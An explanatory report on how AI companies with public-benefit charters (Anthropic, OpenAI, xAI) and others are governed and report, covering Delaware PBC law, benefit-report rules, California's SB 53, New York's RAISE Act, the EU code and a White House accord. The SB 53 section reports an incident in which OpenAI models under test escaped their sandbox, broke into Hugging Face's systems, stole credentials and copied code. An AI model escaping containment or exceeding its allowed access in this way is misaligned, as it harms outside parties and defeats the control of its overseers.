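# Measuring and reporting public benefit at AI companies

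## AI companies with a public-benefit purpose

In public benefit reporting, a for-profit company publishes evidence of how far it has served a purpose other than profit. Several thousand American companies have written such a purpose into their founding documents. They include two of the largest AI developers, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT). Each is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must balance against stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic published a Public Benefit Report in October 2026, and OpenAI has agreed with the attorney general of California to report publicly every year on progress toward its mission. Other developers, including Google and Meta, have no such purpose in their charters but have made public promises about safety. Outsiders find it hard to tell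 whether any of these companies is doing what it promised.

### Boards, charters and duties

Stockholders own a corporation but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can overrule management. Founders create the corporation by filing a charter (in Delaware, a "certificate of incorporation") with the state. The charter sets out the company's purpose, its classes of stock and how many votes each class carries. Delaware's rules matter most here because Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both incorporated there, as are most large American companies.

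Directors look after other people's property and owe fiduciary duties in doing so. A fiduciary must act for someone else's benefit in everything their relationship covers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Ask a MoFo*. Delaware directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves and deliberating before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Directors who meet both duties get wide latitude, an approach the State of Delaware describes in *The Delaware Way* as deference to their business judgment.

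In an ordinary corporation, directors must carry out these duties for the benefit of stockholders. They may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this serves stockholders financially, according to lawyers at Cooley in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). This still leaves a board much freedom in daily business, because it can usually defend spending on safety or charity as good for the company's long-run value. Directors have less freedom when they sell control of the company. The Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, then requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the sale of Twitter as an example. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong person to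 run a public forum, he said, but his bid was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a PBC to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific benefit named in the charter (the "charter purpose"). It defines public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on some group or interest other than the stockholders as such. At least once every two years, the company must also give its stockholders a benefit report, which states how far it has promoted its charter purpose.

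Until July 2026 no Delaware court had ruled on what this balancing means for directors. The first case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and had run short of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue loan from two existing lenders. The terms let the lenders convert their debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last financing round, in 2021. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake in the company from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the suit. He held that the purpose of a PBC director's duties cannot simply be to get the best price, because the director must balance three interests (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing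 Public Benefit Corporations*).

The ruling allows PBC directors to put the public benefit ahead of money but does not require them to. Cook relied on a safe harbour in the statute, which protects directors who inform themselves before striking the balance and have no conflict of interest, unless their decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That safe harbour can also protect a board that favours profit. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue to enforce the balance, since the directors owe them no duty. Only stockholders can, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. PBC directors therefore have a legal duty to consider the public but face very little legal risk if they do so badly, so much of their accountability depends on what other people can find out about the company's conduct.

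A nonprofit has no stockholders and may not distribute profits to owners, and its directors owe their duties to its mission. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits and can go to court on their behalf. A nonprofit can control a for-profit company, typically by holding the right to appoint its board. The controlled company may be an ordinary corporation or a PBC, and its directors then answer to a body with a duty to the nonprofit's mission.

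The label "Certified B Corp" is separate from these legal forms. The nonprofit B Lab awards it to companies of any form that meet its social and environmental standards. The exact number of PBCs and similar companies is unknown, and Delaware publishes no usable list of them. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, from New York University's Grunin Center, reports close to 7,000 that could be verified from public data in 13 jurisdictions. Many of those may be dormant, since only about 1,000 of the 3,000 or so in Colorado were in good standing.

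### Which developer has which form

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, gives its charter purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has changed the wording once. Willison (2026) compared the company's certificates and found that the 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later text drops the three kinds of improvement and adds a time horizon, which if anything makes the purpose harder to measure. Two groups hold most of the formal power over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the directors, with limits on one of those seats. The seven co-founders together hold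 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

OpenAI combines two of the forms. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, with a cap on investors' returns. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation initially owned 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation has control despite its minority stake because it holds a special class of stock with the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors.

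OpenAI's nonprofit and its PBC share one mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that can do most human work as well as people can.) The PBC's directors balance this mission against other interests in most decisions, as at any PBC. On safety and security matters, however, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt model releases.

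In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called this rule a critical requirement but regretted that it leaves out other areas where money and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. The group, which had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, also noted that nearly the same people sit on both boards. If those people come to identify mainly with the company, the nonprofit's right to hire and fire directors is of little use.

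OpenAI has described its mission less consistently in other documents. Fortune (2026) reviewed nine of the nonprofit's annual tax filings and found six changes to the mission statement, the last of which removed every reference to safety. The attorney general of Delaware, by contrast, described the mission in October 2025 as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. The charter is the legally relevant text, and the California agreement ties both bodies to the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate. Still, a reader judging OpenAI's progress has to decide how far "benefits all of humanity" covers safety, and OpenAI's own paraphrases do not settle that question.

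xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, took on a public-benefit purpose and then gave it up. Nevada's business portal, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), lists its formation as a for-profit corporation on 9 March 2023. The following month xAI amended its charter to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the PBC. Its stated purpose was "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", a phrase that would suit a bakery as well as an AI developer. The status brought with it a duty to publish a yearly report on the company's public impact, as The Decoder noted in *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

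In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and dropped its benefit corporation status without announcing it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, records that xAI kept describing itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in a lawsuit against OpenAI, most recently in May 2025. SpaceX, which has since become xAI's parent, is a Texas corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

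The episode matters beyond xAI because whoever controls enough votes can remove a company's charter purpose. In 2020, Delaware abolished the supermajority vote required to adopt or drop PBC status. OpenAI's PBC also needs the Foundation's written consent to amend its mission, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting.

Google (which owns the AI developer Google DeepMind) and Meta are ordinary for-profit corporations. Both have published frontier safety frameworks, which are their rules for assessing severe risks from their models and deciding what safeguards the models need. These are management commitments, not backed by a public-benefit purpose in either company's charter. Google's 2004 IPO prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but the motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

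A company's conduct cannot be inferred from its legal form. In early 2026 the US Department of War offered Anthropic and OpenAI similar contracts that gave the military wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed with an added condition, and says its guardrails are stronger than those in any earlier classified AI agreement. Both companies could reconcile their choice with their stated purposes. The Grunin Center concluded that the benefit-corporation form had not been a constraint in this case.

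### Profit and purpose as things to measure

These companies can all report their profit in a way that outsiders understand. Revenue and costs are measured in money, so figures from different products can be added together. Accounting rules determine what counts, and an independent auditor examines the annual accounts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, at an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Accounts still need interpreting. Anthropic showed a loss of about $80 billion, while its cash flow for the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to Anthropic's rising share price, which forced it to revalue notes that convert into stock. But a reader who doubts the headline figure can trace it to the item that produced it.

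"The long-term benefit of humanity" is hard to measure because it has no common unit. Suppose that in one year a company's models help chemists find a useful drug, put some translators out of work and give a criminal group a better phishing tool. There is no agreed way to weigh these effects against each other, so they cannot be added into a total. Much of the benefit or harm would also fall on people decades from now, while a report covers a year or two. A company can hire someone to check individual facts, but no profession has settled standards for certifying that humanity is better off.

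Several experts told Ortutay that this leaves companies largely free to choose how they measure their public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worried less about bad faith than about insularity, because people surrounded by colleagues who believe their work is good for humanity may not ask the right questions about how to measure that good. The lawyers at Cooley also see a legal drawback, because a vague purpose makes it harder for directors to show whose interests they considered and why.

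One remedy is to define the purpose more fully in the charter. While OpenAI's restructuring was still under discussion, *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, urged the company to spell out in its charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. That would give later reports a firmer standard to measure against. But the technology changes quickly, and a definition precise enough to measure might be out of date within a few years. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept their purposes broad, so whoever chooses what to report has to make them concrete.

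### The argument for reporting

Why should a report on such a purpose do any good? Its supporters do not need to claim that anyone can add up the benefit of humanity. They need a more modest claim, that published evidence will push a company toward its purpose more than silence would. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The indicators track the purpose. An indicator is something observable that stands in for progress toward an objective, and when it improves, the company must really be doing better by its purpose.
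2. The reported facts are true.
3. People with power over the company receive them.
4. Those people act on them, even at a cost.

If all four hold, reporting disciplines the company, but if any one fails, so does the argument. An imaginary developer might report how often its models refuse dangerous requests. The figure would be useless if the test requests looked nothing like what attackers send, and misleading if the company had miscounted. Even a sound and accurate figure would change nothing if no director or major stockholder read it, or if the directors saw that refusals had fallen sharply and released the model anyway because a delay would lose them a quarter's sales. Kreps had this last situation in mind when she told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

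A company's form determines who holds power over it. At Anthropic, these people are the directors, the trustees who elect most of them, and the founders, who hold a majority of the general vote. At OpenAI, they include the Foundation's board and two state attorneys general. At Google and Meta, they are the directors and stockholders, with outside pressure from regulators and large customers. Because Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, a published safety commitment has to take the place of the charter purpose. With that substitution, the same four premises apply to them as to the PBCs.

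## What the law requires in a benefit report

A statute could do much to make these premises hold by setting the indicators, requiring an independent check of the facts and specifying who must receive them. Delaware's statute does little of this. It lists what a benefit report must contain, but the board decides what to measure and then judges how well the company has done.

### Section 366, element by element

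Section 366 of the Delaware Code requires the report to cover both the purpose in the company's charter and the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. An AI company that exists to benefit humanity must therefore also cover groups such as its employees and users. On both subjects, the report must set out objectives, standards, facts and an assessment.

The objectives are those that the board "has established" to promote the purpose and those interests. They must make a phrase like "the long-term benefit of humanity" more definite. A list drawn up by the communications department would qualify only if the directors had adopted it. But the section does not require objectives to be ambitious or to include a target or date, so "widen access to our models" would qualify, as would "halve the rate at which our models assist cyberattacks by December".

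The standards are the ones the board has adopted to measure progress toward the objectives. They can be single indicators or a published framework. Cooley GO, a law firm's website for startups, advises boards to choose them when the company becomes a PBC and to track them alongside figures such as revenue growth. That is good advice, but the section sets no such deadline. A board could review two years of data and then adopt the standards that make its results look best. It could also replace them before the next report without explaining why.

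The third element, "objective factual information based on those standards", is the strictest of the four. A report made up only of stories about grateful customers would not meet it. The facts must also be based on the company's standards, so if one standard is the share of dangerous requests its models refuse, the company must report that share even when it has fallen, though nobody outside the company has to check the figure.

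Finally, the company must assess its success both in meeting the objectives and in promoting the public benefit. If the board chose the objectives badly, the company could meet all of them and still do nothing for its purpose. A conscientious board would treat this assessment as the hardest part of the report, though the section would allow a one-sentence answer with no reasons.

A company must deliver its first report within two years of becoming a PBC. In Cooley GO's example, a company that became a PBC on 1 March 2025 has until 1 March 2027. The public has no right to see the report. Cooley GO's lawyers have seen reports written as formal notices, letters from the chief executive and slide decks for investors, and they note that young private companies tend to do the minimum.

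Section 366(c) lets a company's charter or bylaws require more frequent reports, publication, or the use of an outside standard or certifier, none of which is required by default. (OpenAI's duty to report publicly every year comes from its agreement with California, not from this section.) Publicly traded PBCs vary in how far they adopt stricter terms of any kind. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) compares the charters of all 19 PBCs that were or had been publicly traded, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions, with those of similar ordinary corporations. Some PBC charters contained several provisions that reinforced the company's public commitment, some contained none, and most fell in between. PBCs whose law firms had more experience with the form were more likely to include such provisions, which suggests that some weak charters reflect inexperience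 more than a wish to avoid commitment.

### The thinnest statement that would comply

Suppose that Brightwater AI, an imaginary PBC, wants to meet the four elements with as little effort as possible. Its board might send this:

> To our stockholders: Brightwater's public benefit is to develop AI that benefits humanity. The board set objectives for 2025 and 2026 to bring our models to more people, contribute to AI safety research and treat our users well. It adopted as its standards the number of monthly users, the number of safety papers our staff publish and the average time we take to answer a complaint. Monthly users rose from 40 million to 90 million. Our staff published twelve safety papers. We answered complaints in two days on average, down from three. The board has concluded that the company met its objectives and promoted both its public benefit and the interests of those affected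 by its conduct.

On a plain reading, these roughly 120 words satisfy section 366. They contain objectives, standards, facts based on those standards and an assessment, and they mention both required subjects.

They also contain very little that a stockholder could use to judge whether Brightwater benefits humanity. The number of users is a commercial figure that a company with no public purpose would also report. A count of twelve papers doesn't show whether anyone read them or whether they made AI safer. The objectives have no targets, so it is hard to tell whether the company met them. Users are the only affected people mentioned, although the company's products may also have put some people out of work and helped others commit fraud. The board could have sent the same statement even if a Brightwater model had helped criminals shut down a hospital's computers during those two years.

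Section 366 also does not require directors to describe how they balanced profit against the company's public purpose. The report must cover the promotion of the public benefit and of affected people's interests, but it need not mention a release that the board delayed on safety grounds, or one that it chose not to delay because a competitor was about to launch. A stockholder could therefore read a fully compliant report without learning that the board had faced any decisions in which pursuing the purpose would cost money.

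The argument for reporting would fail at its first premise even if every figure in Brightwater's statement were true and every stockholder could read it, because the indicators do not track the purpose.

### The model legislation and Nevada

Delaware chose this light approach over a stricter one. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (Grunin Center, 2025) counts 41 states, plus the District of Columbia, that offer some kind of benefit corporation. Many of their statutes follow the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, which was commissioned and promoted by B Lab, the nonprofit behind the B Corp certificate. When B Lab approached Delaware, the committee of lawyers that proposes changes to the state's corporation law was unenthusiastic. Its chairman at the time, Alexander, recalls in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (2016) that the committee generally agreed regulation was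 the better way to protect society, and feared that managers would abuse a broader purpose as an excuse in hostile takeovers. The governor and the secretary of state urged the committee to reconsider, and in 2013 Delaware passed its own statute. B Lab's representatives objected that the statute's reporting rules were too flexible, according to *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015).

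Nevada, where xAI was briefly a benefit corporation, followed the model legislation much more closely than Delaware did. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter differs from Delaware's law on nearly every point that matters to an outside reader.

| | Delaware | Model legislation | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least every two years | Yearly | Yearly |
| Publication on company website | Only if charter or bylaws require it | Required | Required |
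| Filing with the state | No | Yes | No |
| Third-party standard | Only if charter or bylaws require it | Required | Required |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Account of problems | General assessment of success | Circumstances that hindered the benefit | The same, plus a statement by the directors on any material failure |
| Suit over a missing report | No express provision | General right of action that does not mention reports | Express ground for suit |

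Under Nevada's rules, Brightwater would have to publish its statement every year and assess its overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard. Its directors would also have to state whether, in their opinion, the company had failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose, and if so, how. Directors could judge the company generously, but one who knew about the hospital attack would find it harder to sign a statement denying any material failure than to send one that didn't address the question.

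The usefulness of a third-party standard depends on who sets it. Nevada requires the standard-setter to be financially independent of the company, to limit industry representatives to a third of its governing body and to publish its criteria and their weights. But Murray found that most state laws did not control the quality of standards in practice. One winery organised as a benefit corporation gave its third-party standard as "John Franco", apparently a private individual, and there was no procedure for deciding whether this qualified.

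Delaware's reporting rules are light even among similar laws. Colorado borrowed Delaware's PBC form, but the *Benefit report* section of the Colorado Revised Statutes requires PBCs to report every year, describe what hindered them and use a third-party standard. Riso (2025) notes in *Sustainable but Not Accountable* that Italian benefit corporations must publish an impact report covering both results and future goals.

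### Suing over the balance

A stockholder who thinks a PBC's directors have neglected its purpose can sue them under section 365 of the Delaware Code, which contains the duty to balance. The safe harbour on which the court relied in the MPower case protects directors first, and section 365(c) adds two further protections. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. And unless a director has a conflict or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on whether a charter can excuse directors from paying damages and whether the company can cover their costs. Directors could therefore lose such a case and still pay nothing themselves.

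Plaintiffs must also meet the shareholding requirement in section 367, alone or together, on the day they sue. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, it works out as follows:

- Before listing, 2% of $1.5 trillion is $30 billion.
- After listing, the lesser of $30 billion and $2 million is $2 million, or about one share in every 750,000.

Going public thus cuts the stake required to sue by a factor of 15,000. Before the listing, only the founders and a few very large investors could meet the requirement on their own, and people with stakes of that size usually have easier ways to influence a board than suing it. Afterwards, twenty people with $100,000 of stock each could sue together. They would still have to meet the ordinary conditions for suing on a company's behalf, and the safe harbour would still apply.

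Vague purposes make enforcement even harder. The charter of the clothing company Patagonia, a California benefit corporation, includes the aim of a "just, equitable and supportive" workplace, which is more specific than "benefits all of humanity." In June 2024, Patagonia gave ninety customer-service workers 72 hours to choose between moving to another city and leaving with severance pay. Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, points out that the workers had no standing to sue, and thinks that even a stockholder with standing could not have proved a violation of such a vague purpose.

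### Suing over the report

It is unclear whether such a suit could be brought against a company that sends its stockholders no report, or one like Brightwater's. Section 367 covers actions to enforce the balancing duty in section 365(a), while the duty to report is in section 366. On a literal reading, the 2% threshold does not apply to a complaint about a missing report, so a stockholder with a single share might be able to bring one. But the subchapter does not provide for such a complaint either, and it sets no penalty. The most likely remedy would be an order to deliver the report.

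An empty report is harder to challenge in court than a missing one. Brightwater's statement has all four elements, so a court that wanted to reject it would have to decide how much substance each element needs, with no guidance from the statute. It might be more promising to use the poor report as evidence in a suit about the directors' balancing. Directors who never set real objectives would have some trouble showing that they were informed about the public benefit when they made a decision affecting it. The plaintiffs would need to challenge a particular decision, and the shareholding threshold would apply again. The MPower ruling tested neither approach, because the plaintiffs there objected to a loan.

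False statements in a benefit report carry more risk than sparse ones. Cooley GO warns that a misleading or overly optimistic report can expose a company to liability even if only stockholders receive it. This rule is sensible, but it discourages detail, because someone might challenge each additional claim. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise Brightwater not to expand its short statement.

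Paperwork about the public benefit can also protect directors. An earlier Cooley GO guide advises boards to record in their formal decisions that they balanced the required interests, in order to minimise potential liability. Joo describes a precedent from an ordinary corporation. In the late 1980s the board of Occidental Petroleum committed $50 million to build a museum for its chief executive's art collection, and up to $35 million more toward running it. The Delaware courts let the decision stand, and accepted the company's own annual reports, which described the goodwill the collection had earned, as sufficient evidence of a benefit to the company. A benefit report might likewise help protect a PBC's board by recording that it had considered the public.

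The model legislation provides only weak enforcement of the reporting requirement. Section 305, reproduced in Prince's *B Lab Statutory Model*, allows suits over any "obligation, duty, or standard of conduct" in the statute, which is broad enough to cover the report. But plaintiffs need 2% of a class of shares, with no cheaper alternative for listed companies, and they cannot win damages from the company for failing to create a public benefit. Joo adds that the model specifies no consequence for a missing or inaccurate report. Nevada, by contrast, explicitly allows suits over a missing report and lets the court award plaintiffs their expenses if the company had no justification.

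A few states went further, as Murray recorded in 2015. Florida's courts could order companies to pay the legal fees of stockholders who exposed a missing report. New Hampshire could dissolve a company that failed to make its report available. In Minnesota, a company whose report was more than 90 days late lost its benefit status. Murray considered Minnesota's rule flawed because a company that no longer wanted its public purpose could drop it by not filing, and so avoid the stockholder vote otherwise required.

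### How many companies report

With so little enforcement, many benefit corporations appear not to have reported, at least in the early years. Murray carried out the best-documented count in July 2014. He started with all 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia, the only states that had a benefit corporation law in force before 2012 and made formation dates freely available. All four states required a public report every year. Of the 123, 23 had dissolved, merged or become inactive, leaving 100. Murray searched the website of every company that had one and wrote to the 24 that did not. He finished within a week so that companies would not hear about the search and rush to produce a report.

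He had expected to find reports for 30% to 60% of the companies, but he found eight. Five came from California, three from New York and none from the other two states. Only two of the companies without websites replied, and both admitted that they had no report. Leaving out the 22 that never answered would raise the rate only to about 10%.

Murray suggested three causes: the law was new and few people understood it, most of the companies were tiny, and none of the four states had an express penalty or required companies to file the report with a government office. The first two hardly apply to a large AI developer with a legal department. Patagonia, one of the larger companies in the sample, did report. So the 8% figure is poor evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI would skip a report, though it does show that few companies reported when compliance depended on their goodwill and spare time.

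Murray also gives a British comparison that isolates the effect of enforcement fairly well. Community interest companies, a British legal form for social businesses, have their own regulator. In 2015 that regulator worked part-time with a staff of six and a budget under £300,000, but it oversaw more than 10,000 companies and received reports from nearly all of them. Many of these companies must have been as small and inexperienced as the American ones. However, the British figure only measures whether companies filed reports, which could all have been as thin as Brightwater's.

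Nobody can repeat Murray's count for Delaware, whose law governs the largest AI companies with a public-benefit purpose. Delaware companies may send their reports to stockholders alone, so an outsider who finds no report on a company's website cannot tell whether the company broke the law or complied privately. The public therefore cannot work out the state's compliance rate.

Lucas, a professor whose work appears in the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation* (2023), used computer-aided text analysis to study benefit corporations that do report, and linked certification by B Lab to more extensive reporting on social impact. Certification may lead companies to report more, or companies that already take the subject seriously may be more likely to seek certification. Patagonia fits the second explanation, since its policy of giving 1% of sales to environmental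 groups dates from 1985, long before any state had a benefit corporation law.

### The case for flexible standards

There are serious arguments for Delaware's approach. Benefit corporations include bakeries, blanket makers and software companies, and a measure that suits one may be useless for another. Murray, despite his criticism, could think of few figures that every company should report. He suggested the share of employees paid a living wage, but noted that some industries pay far more than others whatever their merits. At an AI developer that share would probably be close to 100%, and readers would learn nothing about its models from it. Murray also worried that detailed rules would stifle innovation and weaken the motivation of companies that wanted to do good anyway. Cooley GO adds that a light duty lets a small company start with something simple and improve it as it grows.

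Experience with B Lab's own standard supports the defence. Under the system Joo describes, companies seeking certification answered questions in five categories (governance, workers, community, environment and customers) and needed 80 points out of 200, with no minimum in any category. Nespresso, known for its disposable coffee pods, won certification in 2022. Its lowest hourly wage was blacked out in the public version of its answers. A year later, B Lab refused to recertify the bicycle-parts maker Chris King, which had developed low-waste machining and used canola oil in place of toxic lubricants. According to Joo, B Lab seemed not to understand the company's technical innovations and suggested that it buy carbon offsets to raise its score. If a general questionnaire is poorly suited to assessing a bicycle-parts maker, it would probably be no better for assessing the risks of a frontier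 AI model.

The main drawback of flexibility is that readers cannot compare companies. Horton (2019), in *Rising to Their Full Potential*, argues that state laws give so little guidance that the resulting reports have no common form, and calls for a uniform disclosure regime. Such a regime may be too much to ask of all benefit corporations, because a bakery and a blanket maker have little to compare. It is more reasonable for the few companies that build the most capable AI models, because they sell similar products to similar customers and pose similar dangers. An indicator that fits one of them will often fit the others.

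The defence also covers only part of Delaware's statute. It is a reason to let each board choose its own standards, but not to let the board choose them after seeing the results, drop them when they become embarrassing, or keep the report from the public. Murray proposed a compromise in which each company, or the body whose standard it uses, would pick at least a few quantities that suit the company's purpose, and the company would have to report the same ones for a set period, perhaps five years. If its business changed, it could switch with the approval of its stockholders and the standard-setter. Brightwater could still choose to count its safety papers under such a rule, but it would have to keep reporting the number even in a year when it published none.

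## Disclosure laws and pledges that apply to any AI company

Delaware's section 366 applies only to PBCs, so Google and Meta do not have to write a benefit report. Newer laws cover any company that trains the most powerful models, whether or not it is a PBC. These laws address the risk that a model will contribute to a disaster, which is a narrower subject than public benefit, but they require much more on that subject than Delaware does, and they carry fines.

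### California's SB 53

The most detailed American disclosure law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

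SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition would exclude a model that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people one at a time, however many it harmed.

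A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the capabilities at which it considers a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the protection of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must follow this framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and its reasons. By contrast, a PBC's board can replace its standards under section 366 without explanation. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far third parties took part.

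The state receives some information that the public does not. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027 the office will report on incidents every year, but only in totals that do not identify the companies.

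The law also requires large developers to let employees who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously, and to share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors therefore have at least one legally guaranteed way to hear about concerns other than from the chief executive.

A violation, which includes a failure to follow the company's own framework, can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes. Lawmakers weakened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and removing assessments of internal use from public disclosure, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, according to a separate analysis by the California Legislature.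 SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, but such statements are hard to detect without audits.

SB 53 also did not cover a hack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). They stole internal credentials and copied private code, and OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It described the hack as a potential "warning shot", the sort of event that an early-warning system ought to pick up. The law probably did not apply because of how it defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or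 bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The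 law firm Davis Polk notes that large developers will have to publish risk frameworks and follow them, file disclosures and report safety incidents. Hochul's office said the deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The Act also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This may matter more than the penalties, because a regulator can close a gap like the one the Hugging Face hack exposed faster than a legislature can. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too. Congress could override all three laws. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill that would have replaced significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) judged it not clearly better than passing no bill.

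The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's SB 53, because it presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure. The Act is compulsory, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is an optional way for developers to show that they comply with it. Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to write a framework and to assess four risks: weapons of the kinds that SB 53 lists, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not cover. They also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, to use independent evaluators in most cases, and to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

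Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The public gets much less information under the code than regulators do, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

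### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

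- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

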